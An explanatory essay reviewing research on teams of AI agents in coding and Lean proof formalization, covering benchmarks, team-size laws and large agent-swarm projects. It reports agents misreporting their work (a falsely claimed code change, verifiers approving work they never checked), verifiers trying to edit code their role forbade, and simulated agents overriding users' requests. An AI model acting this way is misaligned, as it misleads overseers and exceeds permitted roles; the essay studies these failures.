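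The agent broke its commitment and also sent a poor message. The message gave a line number and a tick but not the line itself, and the partner couldn't check the other branch. The partner didn't question the claim, so it seems to have believed that the parameter was there. Pasting the finished line into the message would probably have exposed the mistake.

Wrong beliefs caused 42% of the failures, broken commitments 32% and poor communication 26%. When the cause was a wrong belief, an agent had usually heard what its partner was doing but carried on as if the partner weren't doing it. For example, one agent was writing a pattern to recognise GUIDs, a kind of identifier, including the curly braces around them. It warned its partner that adding a second copy would cause a conflict. The partner said it would add the complete section anyway, with its own GUID pattern. The merged code kept the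 partner's pattern, which left out the braces, and the tests failed.

In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, Zhu says agents talk like people but have a lot to learn about how language works in a social context. The paper's more specific guess is that training teaches models to be wary of claims they can't check, and that a partner working on another branch can offer little besides such claims.

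### Whether human pairs do better

The January paper contrasts its results with human teams, whose productivity it says typically improves with extra members. That isn't always true in software. According to Brooks's law, adding people to a late project makes it later. The paper also didn't test any human pairs.

In the version of their paper that Khatua and colleagues presented at a conference in October 2026, human pairs solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents under the same constraints solved three out of ten. This is good evidence that splitting the work isn't what makes the agents fail. Coordination can have lowered the human pairs' success rate by at most ten percentage points, because people working alone couldn't have solved more than 100% of the tasks.

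Part of the gap between nine and three must come from programming skill, since even the best single agent in the January paper failed on about half of the tasks. The October version accounts for this by looking at tasks where each agent can solve its own feature alone. The best models still failed on about half of these when they worked in pairs. Some of those failures may be due to chance, because an agent that gets a feature right once may get it wrong the next time, but chance is unlikely to explain such a high failure rate.

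### Taking turns and following rules

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested several alternatives to putting two agents on separate branches and hoping they communicate sensibly. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model. Some tasks were contradictory, so the two agents had to change the same code in ways that clash unless someone designs a joint solution. In complementary tasks, two pieces of code had to fit together, which fails if, for example, one agent's function returns a list when the other agent's code expects a dictionary.

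The last column gives the cost in tokens on contradictory tasks, relative to one agent doing everything.

| Arrangement | Contradictory tasks solved | Complementary tasks solved | Cost |
|:--|:--|:--|:--|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| The same, but each also sees the other's task | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |
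| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |

The 16% is weak evidence of how often agents clash on ordinary projects, because the researchers kept a contradictory task only if merging two correct separate solutions failed. Comparing the arrangements is more informative. A message channel helped only a little, and even the best of several versions reached 32% on the contradictory tasks. But when each agent also received the other's full task, the pair did almost as well as a single agent. Agents in the hidden-profile experiments improved similarly once they saw everyone's facts at the start. So a developer who knows both tasks should describe both to each agent, or give both tasks to one agent, which is cheaper.

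Taking turns worked about as well as sharing the tasks and cost less than half as much, since the second agent could see the code that its own work had to fit. But on contradictory tasks, the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23% of handovers. Showing agents the history of earlier edits raised overwriting from 15% to 30% of handovers across both kinds of task, because agents often mistook their predecessor's edits for failed attempts at their own task. Taking turns also means agents can't work at the same time, and with a hundred agents the queue would be very long.

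Another remedy is to give the team rules. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents propose rules after running into problems, such as requiring review of any change to an interface that other code relies on. Once the team adopts a rule, software applies it to whoever holds the relevant role, including agents that join later. On 47 CooperBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, one agent solved 26, two agents without Relic solved 13, and two agents with Relic solved 28. The two-task lead over the single agent could easily be luck, but the increase from 13 to 28 is big.

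On the full benchmark, Relic solved 79.1% of the tasks, compared with 74.4% for an earlier team with a leader and 59.1% for earlier pairs of equal partners. Those pairs could share code through a Git option that lets agents fetch and merge each other's branches, according to the CooperBench documentation. These scores leave out 183 tasks that Du and colleagues considered broken. Even if GPT-5 pairs had failed all 183 in January, they would have solved only 39% of the remaining tasks, so removing the broken tasks can't explain most of the rise to 79.1%. The rest of the rise must come from better models, better tools or better organisation, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

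Teams may have more to offer on longer projects. Du and colleagues ran ten such projects with three different models and measured the share of specified software parts that worked completely in the main version. Single agents delivered 8.2%, a structured team 14.1%, and the same team with Relic's rules 19.8%. The three setups used unequal amounts of compute, averaging 3.4, 4.3 and 7.3 million tokens per run. In a separate test, agents new to a project scored 25.4% without rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when software also applied the rules, so agents evidently don't always follow rules they have only read.

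### Swarms building a game

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of much larger groups. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a code repository and a forum. Anthropic tried five of its models and three ways of organising the agents: telling them to form teams, telling them which kinds of team to form, and making one agent the chief executive.

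Anthropic measured coordination in two ways. The first was the share of pull requests that the swarm had merged by the end. The second was code sharing, which measures how far an agent works on files that others have also written. For a single file, it is the share of the code that came from other agents. The agent's overall score is an average across its files, giving more weight to those it wrote more of. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another. Other agents wrote the remaining 10% and 90%, so its score is

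0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

An agent that never shares a file scores 0.

The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but left most of their work unmerged. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but many conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but they did so by hardly sharing files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, shared a lot of code and still merged most of it.

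Keeping to separate files is a sensible way to divide the work, and human teams often give each part of a program an owner. But some changes affect several parts at once, and a team that can't work on shared files will struggle with those. Sonnet 5's result is therefore an advance, and it suggests that tests of older models can go out of date quickly.

The games were bad whichever model Anthropic used and however it organised the agents. They ran at speeds that didn't suit people, their interfaces made no sense, and they were very hard to learn. Merging a pull request only shows that the code went into the main version, so a swarm can merge every one and still build a game that nobody wants to play. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste, which is plausible because the games stayed bad even when the coordination improved. But Anthropic reported no games by single agents or by people, so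 it is hard to say whether working as a swarm made the games better or worse.

### Planners, executors and verifiers

Many developers try to improve coordination by giving agents different jobs. Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied 1,600 records of agent teams built with seven software frameworks and sorted their failures into 14 types. One major category was misalignment between agents, which would include the misunderstandings in CooperBench. The roles in these frameworks existed only in the agents' instructions, so an agent told to review code could rewrite it instead, and the team's final score wouldn't show this.

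*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the computer's access permissions to keep three roles apart. A planner reads the full requirements but can't change the code. An executor changes and tests the code but sees only a short brief and what the planner passes on. A verifier reads the requirements, examines the executor's work but can't edit it, and approves or rejects the result. A separate program then grades the work.

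The verifiers judged poorly, approving 49% of the submissions that the grading program rejected. The rate ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini-3 Flash. Many verifiers never gave a verdict, and counting those cases as rejections lowers the overall figure to 22%. Some approved the work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that it was finished. They accepted false statements about code they could have checked, which somewhat weakens the idea that agents fail at teamwork because they are too reluctant to trust a partner. That idea fits better with CooperBench, where agents ignored true statements about code they couldn't see.

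Information also got lost between the planner and the executor. On average, the planner's messages contained 79% of the important terms in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the executor's commands and their results. An executor can follow an instruction without repeating its wording, so the real loss is probably smaller.

Enforcing the roles had no clear effect on how often teams succeeded, but it did change how they worked. Verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times when only their instructions prohibited it, and 72 times when permissions blocked it.

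Across 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash, the full team scored an average of only 0.5 points higher than a single agent with full access, a difference that could easily be chance. The team scored 15.7 points higher on the fifth of tasks where the single agent did worst, and 7 to 10 points lower on the three-fifths where it did best. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help with tasks that a single agent finds hard. But some of this pattern would appear even if teams made no difference. A task on which the single agent has an unlucky run is more likely to fall in the lowest fifth, and almost any second attempt at it will look like an improvement.

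The value of the verifier is also in doubt. In the same 155 tasks, removing it raised the average score by 5.5 points. But *Global Coherence* (2026), which reanalysed other TeamBench runs with six models and 28 tasks, found that removing it lowered the success rate by 11 to 12 points. In the reanalysis, the team succeeded 35.4% of the time under the default grading rule, and a fully informed single agent 15.9%. Most of that gap arose because single agents often omitted the required final sign-off. Without the penalty for omitting it, the figures were 36.0% and 31.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

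TeamBench also includes 40 sessions with people. Teams of three people took a median of 26 minutes and 39 actions, compared with 11 minutes and six actions for people working alone. Team members rated the verifier's role highly, and only 4 of 32 answers named missed verification as a main cause of failure. These are self-reports, so they can't show that human verifiers approved less bad work than the agents did. When one person worked with two agents, sessions took a median of three minutes and two actions, and the person approved the result in 16 of 17 sessions.

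## Team size and structure in controlled experiments

Most of the coding teams in these tests had two or three members. A bigger team can do more work at once, but its members must keep each new colleague informed. Fred Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, made this argument in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the source of Brooks's law. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three people have three possible lines of communication, ten have 45, and a thousand have 499,500. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, note that this formula counts possible conversations rather than actual ones.

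Suppose everyone on a team works 40 hours a week and has to spend one of those hours talking to each colleague. In a team of ten, each person has 31 hours left, so the team has 310 hours for other work. A team of twenty has 420 hours, but a team of thirty has only 330, and a team of 41 has none. Large organisations avoid this by arranging the work so that most people never need to talk to each other.

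### Output per person in open-source teams

*From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (2016), a blog post, summarises a paper of the same name by Scholtes and colleagues, who analysed more than 580,000 commits (saved changes) in 58 open-source software projects to see how output varies with team size. They measured each developer's output by the number of characters changed. In projects with more than 50 people active in a given week, the average was about 1,000 characters per person, no more than a tenth of the average in projects with only a few. In their fitted model, doubling a team's size was associated with a fall of about 22% in the weekly output of each active developer. But the data varied enormously, and team size accounted for only 8% of the variation.

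An earlier study by Sornette and colleagues found the opposite, that output grows faster than team size. It measured output by counting commits, and Scholtes and colleagues object that this favours large teams. Fifty active developers must have made at least 50 commits, however small, and people on large teams tend to split their work into smaller commits to avoid conflicts.

Average output could also decline without any developer becoming less productive. The blog post points out that a few core developers write most of the code in these projects, so the average falls whenever casual contributors join. Scholtes and colleagues got similar results after removing everyone who had committed only once, but their data still included people who had committed only twice. A reply to their paper, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), also stresses how hard it is to say who is on the team in an open-source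 project. The dispute continues in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024), which cites a study of projects with fewer than 20 contributors in which output grew faster than team size.

As teams grew, productivity fell much more in some projects than in others, which may be the most useful finding for anyone designing a team. It fell least in a project that collects descriptions of more than 7,000 separate software libraries, each maintained by its own small group. It fell most in a framework for building websites, where many developers edited the same parts of the code. Across the 58 projects, productivity tended to fall faster where this shared editing increased faster as teams grew.

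### Simple and complex problems

Experiments can show how a different team would have done on the same job, which these records can't. The University of Pennsylvania's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform a group of individuals working alone?* describes an experiment by Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues (2021). Participants assigned students to rooms. Each student was worth a different number of points in each room, and some assignments were against the rules. For example, students A and J couldn't share a room or have adjacent ones. The researchers made the problem more complex by adding students, rooms and rules while keeping everything else the same.

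On the most complex versions of the task, groups were as fast as their fastest members. *The Task Space* summarises the result as groups outperforming individuals only when the task is complex enough. In an MIT Sloan article, Almaatouq advises managers who want a workable solution quickly to give complex problems to a group and simple ones to people working independently.

*The Task Space* also reports a broader experiment with 1,231 people, who did 20 tasks alone or in groups of three or six. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Do Teams Outperform Individuals*, the value of working in a group varied widely from task to task. Results from a room-assignment puzzle are therefore weak evidence about how teams would perform on a task like writing a compiler.

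### Amdahl's law

Even a team that wastes no time on coordination can only go so fast, because some steps have to wait for others. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, worked out the limit for computers with several processors. If p is the parallel share, the fraction of a job that different workers can do at the same time, then n workers can finish the job at most S times as fast as one:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

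If a job takes one worker ten hours, and nine of those hours of work can be divided among several workers, five workers can do that part in 1.8 hours. The remaining hour of work can't be divided, so they finish in 2.8 hours, about 3.6 times as fast as one worker.

| Parallel share | 5 workers | 1,000 workers | No limit on workers |
|:--|:--|:--|:--|
| 0.95 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
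| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Under Amdahl's law, raising the share of a job that can be done in parallel from 90% to 95% speeds up a team of a thousand far more than adding another thousand workers. But the law assumes that the job stays the same size. Gustafson's law, a related rule, applies when a team uses its extra members to take on a bigger job in the same time. If serial steps always take up 10% of the time and the rest of the work grows with the team, a thousand workers get about 900 times as much done as one (0.1 + 0.9 × 1,000). A company with a thousand agents might therefore be able to test a vast number of designs without finishing any single design much sooner.

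### One to five agents on twenty subtasks

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested whether agent teams obey Amdahl's law. Teams of one to five agents wrote a library of mathematical functions, analysed simulated data or drew a picture in code. Each job had 20 subtasks and came in three versions, in which 90%, 50% and 20% of the subtasks could be done in parallel. In the first version, 18 subtasks were independent of each other. In the second, ten formed a chain in which each needed the one before, and in the third, 16 depended on each other. All the agents in a team ran the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

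In the first experiment, the researchers assigned each agent's subtasks in advance. More parallel jobs sped up more, as Amdahl's law predicts, and the most serial ones gained almost nothing. Even on the most parallel jobs, teams typically worked only about 2.2 times as fast as one agent, while the limit under Amdahl's law is 1.8 times for two agents and 3.6 for five. GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams accounted for most of the shortfall, and Claude teams were not significantly below the limit.

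In the second experiment, the agents had to divide the work among themselves. The median team ran at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for teams with assigned subtasks. Some agents edited the same file at the same time, some replaced another agent's finished file, and some started subtasks that depended on work not yet done. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. The agents also occasionally sent each other encouragement, and spent whole rounds exchanging messages without completing anything.

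Letting agents choose their own work had one advantage. With fixed assignments, everyone may have to wait for a slow agent, while agents that choose their own work can pick up what the slow one hasn't started. The median per-round gap between the slowest agent and the average was 2.64 seconds with fixed assignments and 1.42 seconds without them. On these tasks, the time saved was far too small to make up for the confusion.

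This comparison overstates the benefit of central control, though, because the researchers divided the work themselves, already knowing which subtasks depended on which. A lead agent on a real project would have to work out those dependencies from the code, which would take time, and it would sometimes get them wrong. Teams with assigned work could also be very wasteful. On the most serial jobs, they used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent, on average, to work 1.13 times as fast.

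### Teams and single agents with the same budget

Kim and colleagues measured how often single agents and teams succeeded when given equal compute, across 260 configurations. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

The researchers tested nine models and four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents never communicated, and a final step joined their outputs. Centralised teams had a lead agent that assigned work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, the members debated until they agreed. Hybrid teams had a lead agent but also let members message each other. The table compares a single agent with the highest- and lowest-scoring kinds of team reported for each benchmark. It gives relative changes, so +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

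| Type of task | Success rate of one agent | Highest team result | Lowest team result |
|:--|:--|:--|:--|
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |

The average over all the teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but results varied widely between tasks. To build a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the blocks in place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs didn't need their own agents, because a lookup is instant and every agent could already see the inventory. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could study regulation and news,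 another the company's official filings and a third its operations, which gave the lead agent useful findings to combine.

The shared budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt. A single agent spread this over about 7 turns, a centralised team over 28 and a hybrid team over 44, which left roughly 670, 170 and 110 tokens per turn. It isn't surprising that agents reason badly with 110 tokens per turn. In the long software projects that Du and colleagues studied, even a single agent used an average of 3.4 million tokens, so a few thousand tokens of coordination would hardly matter there. The experiment is good evidence about dividing a small budget, but it doesn't show that teams fail with a large one.

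### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues' best-known result is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. The figure comes from a statistical model of all 260 configurations. In this model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × b

where b is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at b = 0.17, which the researchers convert to about 45%. This makes intuitive sense, since a team has fewer failures to fix when one agent already does well, but its members still have to coordinate.

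The published version reports that, on the bug-fixing and command-line benchmarks, the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). It calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The rule has exceptions. On office tasks, single agents averaged well above 45%, but decentralised teams still did a little better. Where single agents averaged below 45%, teams showed a large gain only on financial analysis.

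The statistics are also less reliable than the 94% suggests. The 0.040 in the formula is not significantly different from zero, so the threshold could be some way from 45%. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and after the researchers corrected for this, the term that produces the threshold was no longer significant. The single agent's success rate still predicted the team's, but mostly because tasks that are easy for a single agent are also easy for a team. The bug-fixing and command-line tests used just 20 tasks per configuration, so chance may also have contributed to the results, as it may have in TeamBench.

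The full statistical model explains 37% of the variance in success rates across unseen configurations (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added almost nothing to these predictions. The full model is better at ranking arrangements, and correctly predicted the best one for 87% of unseen configurations. However, those configurations came from the same six benchmarks used to fit the model, and predicting success rates on an unfamiliar kind of task proved much harder.

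### What the error amplification figures mean

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work coordination failures create, not of how much more often teams fail. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, 1.18 times the single-agent rate of 53.4%. Centralised teams failed 53.7% of the time, about the same as single agents.

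A lead agent that checks the work seems to help, but by much less than a comparison of 17.2 with 4.4 implies. Error amplification alone didn't significantly predict success once the statistical model included the other measures. The published version does report a significant combined effect, in which amplified errors go with worse results where single agents do well.

The independent teams also had an unnecessary handicap. The final step joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so one agent's wrong answer went into the result. A company that ran ten agents separately would surely at least keep the majority answer, as is usual in comparisons that use independent attempts.

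### Newer models with bigger budgets

The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier. In October 2026, Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* compared single agents with teams on Vibe Code Bench, a programming benchmark, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each team had a lead agent that could start subagents. Vals AI ran each model at medium and maximum reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

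The teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as the single agents. Their scores differed significantly from the single agent's in only one of the four comparisons, the one using Sol at medium effort. Vals AI concludes that a team can raise performance, but that developers should consider paying for more reasoning effort instead.

### From eight agents to a hundred

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents using two of Google's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. They write that beyond three or four agents, each agent's share of a fixed budget becomes too small for good reasoning, but Flash's peak at seven suggests this limit varies.

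In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of up to 100 agents. They divided data equally among the agents, who had to exchange messages or files until each could give the full answer. The 30 tasks came in three levels. One first-level task is finding the largest number, where each agent can find the largest in its own share of the data and pass it on. In second-level tasks, such as calculating a moving average, agents mainly need data from their neighbours. In third-level tasks, such as sorting a list, any agent may need data from any other.

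With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the success rate of two agents was 15 to 49% lower than that of one agent with all the data. With 50 agents, it was 80 to 100% lower on the second and third levels. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the three models. Its success rate on the easiest level stayed above 40% even with 100 agents, but it never succeeded on the hardest level with 50 or more.

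Liu and colleagues think the agents often gather enough information but fail to combine it. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek's teams scored 88% with partial credit but only 62% without it. However, the test makes large teams look worse than they might in practice. Every agent had to produce the complete answer, whereas a real team usually needs only one member to have it. The total amount of data also grew with the number of agents, so larger teams had larger problems to solve.

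Wu and colleagues looked for the best number of agents for web development. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight applications, such as an online shop and a library system, using a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot. As teams grew, the number of tokens used per agent fell to a minimum at around eight agents, then rose. Wu and colleagues call this minimum the "empirical optimal agent population".

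Eight is a doubtful optimum, because total token use rose with every increase in team size and was lowest for a single agent. Suppose one agent uses 100,000 tokens to build an application and eight agents use 400,000 to build the same one. Use per agent has halved, to 50,000, but the application costs four times as much. The extra agents would be worth the money only if they made the application better or finished it sooner, and tokens per agent doesn't measure either.

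The researchers then borrowed an idea from Brooks, who thought a programming team should resemble a surgical team, with a few specialists supporting one person in charge. In their version, a coordinator assigns the work, and specialists message each other only when their parts depend on one another. If every message goes through the coordinator, ten agents need nine lines of communication instead of 45. The team produced work of similar quality to other multi-agent systems and used a similar number of tokens, but it took longer.

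### The same agents in a different structure

A developer with ten agents can run them as one group or split them into separate teams. Lattimer and colleagues compared these options in an experiment called ProgramLab and found that the better structure scored up to 13 points higher, but which one was better depended on the task. Management researchers have long argued the same about companies, under the name contingency theory. So developers who have settled on the number of agents still have to test how to organise them.

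Team performance also depends on whom each agent works for. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) simulated people who had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four simulated settings, groups did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Larger teams sometimes stalled, and some agents overrode other people's requests or made unsupported claims about them.

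The remedy depended on the problem. When agents shared a budget, appointing a leader and stating clear priorities helped. For food orders, making agents read their messages before they could order rescued more failed orders than trying again did.

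## A thousand agents formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem

Most teams in the controlled experiments had fewer than ten agents. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that a team of 1,000 agents had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check, in 28.7 hours. Dozens of agents had needed 11 days for an earlier version, which Anthropic published in September. The result is weaker evidence than it may seem that a thousand agents can work like a thousand-person organisation, because a program checked every step of the agents' reasoning, and the November team also had a newer model and a head start.

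### Why a proof is easy to divide

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The proof was hard to check. According to Anthropic, several mathematicians had been studying an earlier version for two months when one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap, and Wiles then spent a year trying to fix it.

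Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians skip steps they consider obvious and cite older papers for others. A Lean proof has to include all these steps, except those already in a library such as Mathlib, the main collection of mathematics written in Lean.

This is tedious, but it makes the work easy to divide. Suppose theorem C follows from A and B. One agent can prove that C follows while two others prove A and B. None of them needs to know how the others' proofs work, as long as all three use exactly the same statements of A and B. Lean then checks that the pieces fit together. The pairs of agents in CooperBench had no such check, so each agent had to rely on what its partner said about code it couldn't see.

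People divide formalization work the same way. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich describes a project where software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend each volunteered to prove one goal. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says mathematicians love that it lets them work with people they have never met.

### Dozens of agents and eleven days

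Anthropic's first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that the agents duplicated each other's work. They could use Lean to check whether a proof was correct, but not to find out which proofs the project still needed.

The solution was Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng and his collaborators had designed at Columbia University. It kept a graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and the others could look up which unproved parts were ready to work on. Each statement and proof had its own file, so agents rarely had to edit the same one. Every statement also had a plain-language description, which helped agents find and reuse earlier results.

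With Prove2Me, the agents finished in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. The proof contains 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal. People did comment on priorities. For example, Peng told the agents to finish an important theorem by Barry Mazur soon.

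The agents also reviewed each other's statements. Lean rejects faulty proofs but doesn't flag false statements, so an agent could waste days trying to prove one. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that it held in a particular case. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove the lemma. All the agents ran the same model, so copies of a model can catch some of each other's mistakes, though a counterexample is easy to recognise, which probably helped. Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so they can't show how often reviewers missed something.

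The agents knew things that their shared records didn't capture. One agent took over a step that the team expected to take weeks and finished it in two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because a proof it had written days earlier already contained the hard part "in disguise". Another agent might well have started from scratch.

The agents produced a correct proof, which is a great achievement, but working separately also made their code repetitive and hard to maintain. In Claude's own assessment, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of text elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. When Anthropic updated to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. A project at Imperial College London, funded until 2029, is formalizing the theorem more slowly, but its members write general results that other mathematicians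 can read and reuse.

### A thousand agents and one day

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the November experiment, which tested whether agents could manage without Prove2Me or a researcher. One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. Under their instructions, the lead was to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were to ask the lead if a task was unclear. The agents had to organise everything else themselves.

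They coordinated through a shared database and a Git repository:

1. A helper claimed a task in the database, where the others could see that someone was working on it.
2. It wrote the proof on its own branch and checked it with Lean.
3. It asked to merge the proof into the main version, where a grading program checked the required statements.
4. It logged the finished work in the database and could leave notes for others.

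Databases of this kind can handle many changes at once, so agents don't overwrite each other's claims. They also reduce the need for agents to message each other, since each one needs to connect only to the database and not to the other 999.

When Anthropic ran about 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. It therefore gave each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine.

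The two proofs differ in much more than the number of agents:

| | September proof | November proof |
|:--|:--|:--|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Model | Roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Starting point | Statement of the theorem, public libraries and published proofs | 60 statements, their definitions, a sketch of the route and 47 proved lemmas |
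| Guidance during the run | Occasional comments from people | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |

The November team was about nine times as fast because it needed a third as many tokens and produced them about three times as quickly (70 million an hour, compared with 23 million). Having more agents can explain the faster output, although a threefold increase is modest for a team at least ten times as large. Perhaps many agents were waiting for Lean or for other agents' results.

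Having more agents probably doesn't explain the lower token use, since larger teams in the controlled experiments usually used more tokens. The newer model and the head start probably helped. The 60 statements were the theorem and 59 milestones towards it, so the agents already had much of the plan. They could also rely on the milestones being provable, whereas the September agents sometimes wrote false statements and had to correct them. Comparing the 47 lemmas with the 29,511 theorems doesn't show how much effort the lemmas saved, because a single lemma can rest on a great deal of earlier work.

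To measure the effect of team size, Anthropic would have to give the same model and materials to teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. The published comparison does show that 1,000 agents can work on one project without chaos. In the experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues, even teams of up to five agents were typically slower than one agent when they had to divide the work themselves.

### The longest proof in mathematics

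In October 2026, Axiom Math published a formalization of an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists every finite simple group. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean.

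The Chinese news article *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Axiom prepared a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, which agents claimed on GitHub. Some agents split theorems into parts or searched for existing results, while others wrote proofs, reviewed statements or combined code.

Early on, agents often proved something slightly different from what the project needed. 机器之心 compares this to proving that a bridge can carry heavy lorries by assuming that its piers are strong enough. Lean accepts such a proof because the conclusion follows from the assumption, even though nobody has shown that the piers are strong. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that rested on unproved assumptions.

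A team of agents can write a lot of correct code while making little progress toward its goal. On 13 October, progress almost stopped. Dozens of agents kept producing code, but the team completed only one stage of the proof that day. The remaining tasks were too large, and the agents couldn't tell how much of each one they had solved. Axiom split the tasks again and required agents to explain how their smaller proofs would combine into the result they needed.

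The agents also found mistakes in the published mathematics. Most were minor, but the agents found a counterexample to a step in a 1986 argument by John Walter. Axiom consulted two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and a theory Solomon had proposed in 1976 suggested another route. The agents completed that route by proving a new result, though Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route that didn't need it. Without the outside experts, more copies of the same agents might not have solved the problem so quickly.

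Axiom's project involved many more people than Anthropic's. Its project site, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues' *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, credits 31 people, including engineers who built and ran the system. The two theorems are very different, so this doesn't show that Axiom's agents were less capable. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the Imperial College project, noted in a discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024) that the classification consists of thousands of results about finite groups, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem draws on many areas of mathematics. He also bet that AI would formalize the classification in Lean before people did.

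### What Lean can't check

A proof checker and good records don't guarantee success. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that coordinated thousands of agents to translate textbooks into Lean. The agents had proof-checking tools, version control and a scheduler that tracked dependencies between tasks. Yet Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the resulting formalization of 26 textbooks was "riddled with errors", while independent experts were satisfied with the work by Anthropic and Axiom.

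Meta published its paper in May, and models improved a lot over the summer. Meta's task of formalizing a textbook may also have been harder in one respect, because every definition and theorem has to match the original, and Lean can't confirm that a statement means what the textbook's author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, so a person can easily check that the agents proved the right thing, and a badly chosen intermediate statement can't weaken the final result.

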